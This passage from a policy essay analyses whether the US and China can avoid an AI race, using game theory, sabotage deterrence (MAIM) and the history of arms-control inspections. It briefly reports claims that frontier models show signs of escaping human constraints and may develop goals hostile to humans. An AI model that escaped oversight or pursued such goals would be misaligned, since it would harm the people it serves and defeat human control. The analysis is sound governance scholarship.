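Two kinds of gesture seem more promising, though nobody has tested either between these rivals. A government could tell its rival about software flaws that its AI systems have found, instead of saving them for its own hackers. Disclosing one flaw would prove little, because an aggressor with hundreds could spare it, but a steady flow would use up the stock an attack depends on. Werbach doubts that either country would give up its ability to use AI for cyberattacks, so sacrificing even part of that ability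 would be evidence of peaceful intent.

The second is to switch off part of a large computing cluster for some months while the rival's inspectors watch. A state in a hurry to break out loses more by this than a state content with the present balance. A government can also choose how much to switch off, and so adjust the stakes as Kydd's model requires. But the gesture would be worthless if the rival suspected that other clusters were hidden.

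### Seeing the danger, and knowing that the other side sees it

A shared danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt only for a government that believes the danger is real. A government that doesn't will still race, so each side has to know that the other sees the danger, and that the other knows they both see it. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

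Doubt at any of these levels can start a race. Suppose Washington and Beijing both see the danger, and each is in the stag hunt with the 36% threshold. Washington thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing sees the danger. That would be enough if Beijing were then sure to restrain, but Beijing will restrain only if it expects Washington to. Suppose Washington also thinks that, if Beijing does see the danger, there is only a 50% chance it believes Washington sees it too. Washington then puts the chance that Beijing will restrain at 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. That is below the threshold, so Washington races, even though both governments see the danger and want to avoid a race.

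Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish three causes of conflict. Mistrust is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do, misperception is an imperfect view of what it has done, and misunderstanding is uncertainty about what it believes, including about you. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation while private ones lead to conflict. If that carries over to AI, an accident that both governments can see and discuss may do less lasting harm than one that only the victim knows about.

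### What do Beijing and Washington believe?

China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI", Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China. Most influential policy advisers in China were unconvinced that AGI was imminent, and its leaders had not made AGI a national priority. There was no sign of a huge state project to build it. The government was promoting the use of AI across the economy, working on a national AI law, and backing a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad.

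Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from spring 2026, gives a similar account. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. The government has made no concerted move to centralise control of the country's compute, which a serious state effort would need. The article is not independent evidence, though, because it draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others.

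Some of this evidence is ageing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, reported that the heads of Chinese AI labs were talking openly about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The argument also has a gap, because a government that isn't racing because it doubts that AGI is near may start once it no longer has that doubt. Its restraint is a reason to trust it today, but doesn't mean that it sees the danger.

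Better evidence on that point appeared in the same month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI, 青原 (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay added that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival, and that no country could handle such risks alone. The journal's website ran the passage again eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), so its publication was hardly an accident. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, though some may read it as the journal's own view, and it does not call for a slowdown.

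A Chinese-language essay for Party readers is probably more informative than a toast at a state dinner, because officials who read it may adjust their work to follow it. Chinese policymakers were also preparing for some of these risks before the essay appeared, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But the essay also serves China's interests as a competitor. It blames unnamed countries' export controls and exclusive clubs for the decline in trust between the great powers, which it says has held up cooperation on military AI.

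Its remedy is to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. Kydd's model gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. A hostile state would gladly cooperate on disaster relief, so its cooperation would reveal little about how it would behave over frontier AI. These projects might still help officials get to know each other, but trust would have to come from steps that a hostile state would be less willing to take.

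American statements are harder to reconcile. Transformer reports that in spring 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. In September, Trump told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that he also insisted robots would not be attacking people any time soon. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent said they also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

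A meeting between leaders is a good way to create common knowledge, because each hears the same words and sees the other hear them. But jacquesthibs notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Most likely, people in both governments see a serious danger, and each government has some evidence that the other does. It is much less likely that either is confident of being believed, since Beijing can quote Trump's jokes about robots and Washington can quote Beijing's remarks about "fearmongering".

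Rivals may not cooperate even if both recognise the danger. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which both governments understand that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. S is then so low that each government would need to be almost certain of the other's cooperation before cooperating itself. A government in that position needs protection against being left behind more than it needs further warnings about the danger.

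### How belief in a race can create one

Suppose two states are in the stag hunt with the 36% threshold, and each sees a 40% chance that the other will restrain, so both restrain. Then one announces that it is in a race and intends to win, perhaps only to get a budget through its legislature. The other lowers its estimate to 30% and starts to race. The first state now has proof of a race that didn't exist before its announcement.

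Parts of this have already happened. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar American programme, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. The following year the White House's AI Action Plan opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that this made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

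So when people make a claim about China to win money or avoid regulation in Washington, they can weaken the people in Beijing whose success would have made the claim false. Still, some people who talk of a race may be sincere, and some of the fears about China's intentions may be correct.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise that shows how quickly such beliefs can lead to escalation. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played out a crisis in which both the American and the Chinese team believed that the first to reach AGI would gain unimaginable power. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. One game with twelve players is weak evidence about the odds of a real war. Still, nobody in the room had AGI,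 so the belief alone was enough to set off the escalation.

### Does good monitoring make trust unnecessary?

When a state is sure to catch a cheater in time, it appears to need no trust in its rival, so even two governments that despise each other could keep an agreement.

But d is a belief too. A state might think it equally likely that the monitoring system catches 80% of breakouts and that the rival has found a way round it, so that it catches none. Its average d is then 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the trust it needs rises from 7% to 57%. With monitoring, the state can worry less about its rival's intentions, but it has to trust the sensors, the inspectors and whoever interprets their findings. That is often easier, because nobody can test a rival's intentions the way engineers can test a sensor. The rival also has to believe the system works, or the fear of being caught will not restrain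 it.

A government may also intend to comply but be unable to make its companies comply. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures that Thorbecke cites. Most are presumably far from the frontier, but Washington would have to believe that Beijing could control the developers of the rest. Beijing would have similar doubts about American companies, which chose to slow down in September and could choose to speed up again.

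If a state is 80% sure that its rival's government means to comply, and 60% sure that this government can hold its companies to the agreement, its trust is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. That is enough when d is 0.5 but not when d is 0.4. Signals of good intentions can't raise trust enough, because the state doubts the government's ability to enforce the agreement. Each government would have to show that it can find a large training run inside its own borders and stop it.

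## Can the threat of retaliation hold an agreement together?

No court can make a great power keep a treaty on AI, but a rival can threaten to race if that power cheats. The threat is useless in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because the game ends before anyone can carry it out. It is more effective between governments that face each other year after year, because one that cheats this year faces retaliation the next.

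### How much patience an agreement needs

Robert Axelrod tested this idea in two computer tournaments, which he described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Experts submitted programs that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, won both tournaments, against 13 and then 61 other entries. Axelrod found the same pattern in the trenches of the First World War, where enemy units that faced each other for weeks often held their fire as long as the other side did.

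To see how much patience this takes, suppose the two states in the running example collect their payoffs every year. (Gan's numbers describe a single choice, so this is a new use of them.) Each state restrains until the other races, and then races forever. Let δ (delta), the discount factor, be the value a state puts on a payoff next year as a fraction of the same payoff now. Keeping the agreement is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T this year and R in every later year. The state keeps the agreement if

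C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With C = 2.5, T = 3.2 and R = 1.0, this is 0.7/2.2, or 0.32. The threat is also credible in this game, because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

Almost any government is that patient. A government that discounts the future at 5% a year has a δ of 0.95 and would keep the agreement even if its rival took 22 years to notice cheating and respond. There is reason to doubt this result, because it assumes that nothing irreversible happens in those 22 years.

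Racing forever is also a harsh penalty for what might be a mistake. If inspectors raise a false alarm once in twenty years on average, the agreement will last about twenty years even if nobody cheats. Milder punishments work only if states are somewhat more patient. If the victim races for one year and then forgives, δ has to be at least 0.7/1.5, or 0.47. Against tit for tat, the most tempting way to cheat is to race every other year, and a δ of 0.7/1.9, or 0.37, is enough to deter it.

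Axelrod and Robert Keohane applied the argument to governments in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). They listed four things that help the prospect of future consequences deter cheating now: long time horizons, stakes that stay regular, reliable information about what others do, and quick feedback when they change course. AI does badly on at least the second and third. The stakes are irregular because progress comes in jumps, and reliable information is hard to get because much of that progress happens inside companies that don't publish it.

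Irregular stakes alone need not end an agreement. With δ at 0.95, a cheater who loses the agreement loses 28.5 in future payoffs, about forty times the usual temptation of 0.7. The agreement would therefore survive a year in which cheating was thirty times as tempting as usual, provided the victim could still punish it afterwards.

### Patient states bargain harder

Patience can also keep states from signing an agreement. James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, but also gives each party more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will have to live with them for a long time.

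Suppose an agreement would give the two states a combined 3.0 a year more than mutual racing. One version of the limits gives the first state 1.7 and the second 1.3, and the other version reverses the shares. A state that accepts the worse version gets 1.3 a year from now on. If it holds out for a year and its rival then gives in, it loses 1.3 once and gains an extra 0.4 in every later year. Holding out is worthwhile in that case if the discount factor δ is above 1.3/1.7, or about 0.76.

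A government with a δ of 0.5 would sign the agreement at once and keep it. A government with a δ of 0.95 would be willing to hold out for five years if it were sure its rival would then yield. The government and its rival may each be sure the other will yield, in which case they spend those years in a race that neither wants.

Limits on compute could easily produce this kind of stalemate, because they might fix the ratio between American and Chinese capacity for decades. A shorter agreement would give the two countries less to fight over, but a country that cheated near the end would also have less to lose.

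### When one breakout ends the game

Repeated play assumes there is always another round. If both states knew that the contest would end in 2035, neither would have any reason to restrain itself that year, so neither could deter cheating in 2034 by threatening to retaliate in 2035. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the agreement would fail from the start.

An uncertain end does much less damage. A 10% chance each year that outside events finish the contest would lower a δ of 0.95 to about 0.86, still far above 0.32. But if the contest ends because the cheater gains a decisive strategic advantage, the cheater has brought about that end itself, and the victim can no longer punish it.

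Let q be the chance that a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden advance, succeeds before the rival can respond. If it succeeds, the cheater gets a payoff of D every year from then on. If it fails, the cheater gets T for one year and R afterwards, as before. The state keeps the agreement if

qD + (1 − q)[(1 − δ)T + δR] ≤ C.

The table gives the highest q at which it does so.

| Yearly value of dominance (D) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
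|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (the same as T) | 36% | 67% | 68% |
| 5 | 14% | 36% | 37% |
| 10 | 5% | 16% | 16% |

If a breakout were certain to succeed, no amount of patience would deter cheating, because the cheater would get at least 3.2 a year forever instead of 2.5. Once a government is moderately patient, more patience makes almost no difference, because a more patient state gives more weight to both permanent punishment and permanent dominance.

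The size of q depends on the response window, the time a state has to detect and answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. In the Perry World House collection, Fearon expects a nuclear power that falls behind in AI to remain able to deter invasion. If he is right, the loser of the race survives, but survival isn't enough to enforce an agreement, because a country ten years behind in AI can't push the winner's payoff back down to R by starting to race. Fearon's argument is therefore better evidence that D is modest than that q is small.

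### Retaliation when developers can respond at any moment

Yearly rounds are a simplification, since a state can speed up on any day. Fudenberg and Koh studied retaliation without rounds, using their model of two firms that either race or keep pace with safety research. Both firms start at the safety threshold, and each threatens to race forever if the other departs from it. For a broad class of profit functions, this threat can keep both at the threshold forever if and only if each firm would rather pace forever than race forever at every level of capability the two will reach.

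This condition includes no minimum level of patience, because each firm sees and answers a departure at once, so the cheater never races alone. As rounds in the yearly game get shorter, δ approaches 1 and the patience condition reduces to the same requirement, that C be greater than R.

If both sides expect racing to be worth more than pacing once AI reaches some future level, they can't have a permanent agreement, even if pacing is better today.

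Fudenberg and Koh also assume here that the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff from their basic model. Above that cutoff, a firm might do better not to carry out its threat. This problem matters most when states consider restarting after a pause.

Threats can't hold together an agreement that neither side wants. If the danger is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough, perpetual racing is the only equilibrium, whatever they threaten. Threats can also enforce an agreement that is much worse than pacing for everyone outside it. Under some conditions, two firms can both earn more than they would by pacing if they take long turns at risky development, each trusting the other to wait.

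### What hidden progress does to the threat

Developers usually have better models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, L, between a firm's internal progress and its deployment of the model, which is when its rival learns of the progress. A firm that starts to race gets a head start of length L. By the time its rival responds, the firm leads by L(1 − g), where g is the speed of safety progress, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

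The effect of the lag depends on how dangerous a race would be:

1. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), no equilibrium sustains pacing at any lag. The firms are better off racing, so there is nothing to enforce.
2. If it is at or above the lower cutoff, and the hazard never reaches the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium only when L is no longer than a critical value, L*.
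3. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium at every lag. Each firm paces even if it thinks its rival may be cheating, because racing is too dangerous to be worth it.

As before, α measures what a firm gains from its own progress and β measures what it loses from its rival's. Both firms racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so even full openness doesn't guarantee restraint.

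L* has a simple formula if the hazard is constant above the threshold. The table below uses the values from the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3). Because the unit of time is arbitrary, the last column expresses the lag as the extra profit a cheater would be earning, compared with pacing, when its rival's response reached the market.

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing (L*) | Cheater's extra profit at that point |
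|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 84% |
| 1.0 | No limit | No limit |

At a hazard of 0.7, two firms with a lag of 0.5 can't sustain pacing, but they can if they cut the lag to 0.15, even with the hazard and their patience unchanged.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before they deploy a model. They suggest that an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, work inside the company and track the capabilities of its unreleased models. The evaluator could report how capable a model is without handing over the model or the methods behind it. The commitment has to be mutual, because a firm that reveals everything to a secretive rival only makes itself easier to cheat.

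For states, the tolerable lag is probably shorter than Fudenberg and Koh's model implies, because they assume that an AI system brings neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. An intelligence service can use an unreleased system to break into networks, and a developer can use one to build the next, so a cheater would start to benefit well before anyone else knew. Hidden systems can also cause accidents, which makes cheating a little less attractive, but disclosure at release would still come too late. The most important information is about systems still in training or in internal use.

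### Sabotage as a substitute for a next round

If a rival might win before anyone can punish it, a state can try to stop the rival's AI project while it is still under way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The parallel is loose, because MAIM threatens to wreck an AI project before it succeeds rather than to punish an attack after it happens.

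The theory depends on three premises: a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate everyone else; its rivals know this and are watching; and they can cripple the project by hacking it, damaging its data centres or, as a last resort, bombing them.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that promises can't remove the fear. An American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Even allies would have reason to worry, because a developer that lets AI design its own successors with little supervision might lose control of them.

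The threat could make restraint a best response without a treaty. Suppose sabotage stops a lone racer with probability m and leaves it ℓ worse off than if it had held back. In the running example, racing is then no better than restraint when

m ≥ 0.7/(0.7 + ℓ).

If a racer that suffers sabotage ends up with R, ℓ is 1.5 and the attack needs a 32% chance of success. This is the same ratio as in the patience condition, because in both cases the racer risks falling from T to R. If ℓ is only 0.5, the attack needs a 58% chance. The ability to sabotage also raises S, since a state that holds back is no longer helpless.

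If ℓ is zero, however, the threat deters a state only if an attack is certain to succeed. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state that stops its own programme loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a racer would also have to pay to protect its data centres and would face escalating attacks if it carried on, which is a reason to think that ℓ is above zero. They also concede that some states may race anyway, but argue that sabotage would still be useful because it slows the project and steers it away from the riskiest methods.

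Threatening sabotage is also different from practising it. In the equilibrium of Root's one-shot game, the two states sabotage each other. MAIM improves on that only if each side knows what will provoke an attack and can avoid doing it.

### Can a state see what it is supposed to stop?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways a state could misread a rival's AI progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare an attack, even though China was only planning a national cloud service. Or it might count the chips correctly but miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model, which cost far less to develop than American frontier models, surprised senior US policymakers in January 2025. Each side would also have a reason to make its progress look slower than it was.

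False alarms are a serious problem even for good intelligence services if breakouts are rare. Suppose the chance of a breakout in a given year is 2%, and the service detects 90% of breakouts but raises a false alarm in 5% of years without one. Nearly three quarters of its alarms would be false. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a rival that was complying with the limits.

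Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone has a doctrine of sabotage. That is fair, but a doctrine of acting on warning signs makes each false alarm more dangerous. Their better answer is that rivals would have time to act. They propose fully automated AI research as the line a state must not cross, and say most projections give such a project months or years to reach superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also assumes that rivals can monitor for some level of progress and interrupt it there. David Abecassis, whose criticisms Hendrycks and Khoja address, thinks the last stretch could take only days or weeks. In that case the line would have to be much earlier, where a rival's work looks more like ordinary business.

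In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney raise the related objection that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague lines can deter too. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly what it would do in return. But attackers would know whether they had caused a blackout, while an AI developer may not know whether its next training run crosses the line.

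### Would the attack stay small?

A state that threatens sabotage can also be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might accept some risk of American dominance rather than risk a nuclear response.

*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, lists the possible attacks in order of escalation. The mildest is hacking training runs, followed by covert damage to data centres, assassinations of researchers and conventional missile strikes. The most extreme is using nuclear weapons, either directly against AI facilities or high in the atmosphere, where one explosion could destroy electronics across a continent. Delaney thinks China would be much less likely to use the more extreme methods.

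Supporters see the ladder as a way to warn a racer, through a minor attack, that it has gone too far while there is still time to negotiate. Yet Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who attacked it, and an attack can't fully work as a warning if the victim doesn't know who is behind it. If a data centre burns down and nobody knows why, the owner may repair it and carry on, or blame the wrong country. But an attacker that identifies itself invites the retaliation that secrecy was meant to avoid. Mueller notes in the Perry World House collection that covert attacks make it harder to deter by threatening punishment. That helps a saboteur that only wants to cause delay, but not one that also wants to send a warning.

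Norms are a further obstacle, because governments treat training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The change might come too late for the first serious case.

### Dispersed and protected computing

Sabotage works best against a few large, fragile targets. Wildeford and Delaney warn that developers could train models across many sites, move the work after an attack or put data centres underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive. Frontier training needs hardware worth billions of dollars, and data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to bury. The supply chain for the best chips is also fragile, and a powerful state could block it for months or years.

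Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that, for the next few years, an attacker could cause delay. Stopping a determined superpower would be harder, and an earlier RAND essay expressed doubt that either country could hit enough targets without nuclear weapons. The attacker's advantage may also fade, since a state that expects sabotage has good reason to prepare for it. A reply posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states might agree to keep their computing centralised so that it stays vulnerable. But that agreement would be arms control, which MAIM was supposed to work without. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this. They write that minimal versions of MAIM need no treaty, but that the more stable ones include verification and enforcement.

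### The debate in 2026

Delaney's review is the most explicit attempt to put odds on the theory. It takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and assigns a probability to each step:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence: about 70%.
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months: about 60%.
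- If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war: about 60%.

Multiplying these probabilities gives 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that the threat of sabotage slows AI by six months or more. But the chance of a delay that long is already 42% by the definition of the second step. The 25% is better read as the chance both that this delay happens and that the United States gives way. The 17-point difference includes cases in which the United States keeps racing under attack, and perhaps fights back.

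Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, are also doubtful. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war to stop another from doing something that looks harmless. They think such a war becomes much more likely if a rival's AI is visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, and recall that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. So the threat is least believable early on, when a small attack might be enough. By the time it is most believable, there is little time left and the attack would have to be large.

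Other recent work gives the threat a smaller role. Fudenberg and Koh list Plan A, the proposed US–China pause, among the schemes that would use the threat of destroying data centres to sustain cooperation. Under Plan A, the threat would back up an agreement, so a state would have inspectors' reports as well as its own intelligence estimates, and its rival would know which acts counted as violations. Delaney expects sabotage to lead towards a deal in any case, because China could hardly expect the United States to tolerate attacks on American projects while China raced ahead with its own.

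RAND's Frelinger and Mueller would instead make the American AI industry more resilient. The two approaches are hard to combine, because protecting the industry well gives a state less reason to fear attack but also deprives its rival of the means of enforcement. Delaney notes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should build data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can look in and, if necessary, break in. The same access would let them steal the models.

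## Can compliance be checked without exposing military secrets?

Access that lets a rival check compliance with an agreement can also help it steal AI models or plan an attack. Monitoring can therefore replace trust only if each government can allow inspections without too much risk to its own security. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control in general.

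### Enough openness, but not too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states bargain over a dispute. One can try to arm, at a cost and without being sure of success, while the other watches. In each round, the watcher either makes an offer or takes a costly step such as war, sanctions or a matching build-up. The state that can arm chooses whether to allow monitoring. Without it, the watcher has only its own spies and satellites. Monitoring makes the watcher more likely to notice any arming, but may also reveal other things that would help it in a war or an arms race.

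Without a deal, the arming state stays closed and arms, and the watcher either tolerates this or responds. Both would save money by settling the dispute without the arming. They can do so in two situations:

- The watcher's own intelligence is good enough to deter cheating. The two states then make a deal without inspections. How good the intelligence has to be depends on how quickly the other state could arm and how much the new weapons would change the balance of power.
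- The watcher's own intelligence isn't good enough, but some level of openness is high enough to deter cheating and low enough that the watcher would rather keep the deal than exploit what it learns. The two states then make a deal with inspections.

If no level of openness meets both conditions, they make no deal.

In the running example, compliance is worth 2.5 and is the better choice once the chance of timely detection, d, reaches 32%. Suppose the watcher could end the agreement and use the secrets it had learned. It would then get 1.0, the value of both sides racing, plus g times the part of d that comes from inspections. The watcher keeps the agreement as long as this total is no more than 2.5. The values of g below are invented.

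| Detection by the watcher's own intelligence | Value of secrets (g) | Detection needed | Highest safe detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 32% | 75% | Deal with inspections |
| 0% | 6 | 32% | 25% | No deal |
| 20% | 6 | 32% | 45% | Deal with inspections |
| 40% | 6 | 32% | 65% | Deal without inspections |

Better satellites can therefore rescue a deal even if they can't verify it by themselves, because inspectors then have less left to find out.

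Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The arming state could allow enough inspection that the watcher would be sure to detect a violation. If it then cheated, the watcher would know at once and could respond as effectively as it could have without a deal. The watcher would therefore risk nothing by signing, and both sides would save the cost of the arms race for as long as the deal lasted.

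This is less reassuring for AI, because arming is pure expense in the model, whereas AI also earns money and helps to treat patients. A state that limits AI may give up more than it saves, and then even perfect inspections would not produce a deal. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar problem in a footnote. Between the world wars, the great powers could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have lost the vehicles' value to the civilian economy. A state that has paused its AI programme may also need time to restart it, so even if it detected cheating instantly, it might be worse placed than it would have been without the deal.

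### Where states accepted inspectors and where they refused

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm this from outside the country. It had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the war, and most of the biological programme became known only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

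Convincing inspections in Iraq would have had to cover Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The United States took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

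Other scholars say that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, proved this at modest cost. But the group worked in an occupied country, so its success is weak evidence of what inspectors could have achieved while Saddam was in power.

The great powers had faced the same problem between the world wars. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies or newspapers would soon report it. Limits on armies and air forces were much harder to check, because factories that made airliners could switch to bombers and conscription could expand an army quickly. Inspections could have helped, and both the British and the French thought intrusive supervision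 of Germany had worked after 1918. But Britain had let its stocks of war material run dangerously low and did not want anyone to find out. If France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The powers reached no agreement on land or air forces.

In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing the numbers of their missiles and bombers. The United States publicly asked for extensive inspections that some of its own officials privately thought unacceptable, and the talks failed. By the 1972 SALT I agreement, satellites could count missile silos, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections. The agreement limited launchers instead of missiles because satellites could see the launchers but not the missiles inside.

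Better satellites may not be the whole explanation. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in their online appendix that the Soviet Union had fewer weapons in 1964, and that an agreement then would have locked in its disadvantage. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that military missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same rockets from the same sites. A decade later, its missiles were in underground silos, and its space rockets were larger and stood on well-known launch pads.

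The talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s led to inspections, but only at the second attempt. The missiles' launchers could move at night, so satellites alone weren't enough to check compliance. In the first round (1980–83), the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" and the Soviet Union refused. As a treaty came closer, the Americans realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories, including work on stealth technology and radar. The CIA recommended doing without on-site inspections altogether.

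In the second round (1985–87), negotiators agreed on narrower inspections, with permanent monitoring at the gates of one missile factory on each side. The Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked much the same from outside. Inspectors used an X-ray scanner to measure a missile's second stage without opening its canister, so they learned which type it was and very little else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a neutron detector that could also tell the two apart.

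But Soviet politics had also changed, and a different Soviet leadership might have turned down the same scanner. Mikhail Gorbachev's ministers had concluded that their generals used secrecy to hide disorder more than military strength. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", and the political leaders overruled him.

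According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending safer inspections would have prevented.

### A ban without inspections

States sometimes sign bans they cannot check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing or stockpiling such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

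Even the discovery of that programme did not lead to inspections. Coe and Vaynman cite a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who write that the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, primarily to protect its own biodefence work. The American government accepted continued uncertainty about Russia to keep foreign inspectors out of its own laboratories.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor model for limits on frontier AI. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it had little to lose from the treaty even if others cheated. A state that stopped developing advanced AI in return for other states' unchecked promises could lose much more.

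### Which technologies are hardest to limit?

Vaynman and Volpe ask why transparency conflicts with security much more for some technologies than for others. Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so this link alone can't explain the variation, and they look at two differences between technologies.

The first difference is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Warships have armour and large guns that cargo vessels lack, while a laboratory that studies a disease may look just like one that weaponises it. When the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector who visits a factory that makes something used in hundreds of products and weapons can learn about all of them.

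Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies, which they regard as every technology states have used as a distinct weapon or weapon platform in modern times. Some changed category as they developed, which gives 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for a deal, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Deals with few or restricted inspections, as with warships and aircraft |
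| **Hard to tell apart** | Deals with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | The "dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites after 1970 |

Nuclear technology shows why the second difference matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's armed forces, and an inspector learns almost nothing there about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their reactors, but they raised no wider military objection.

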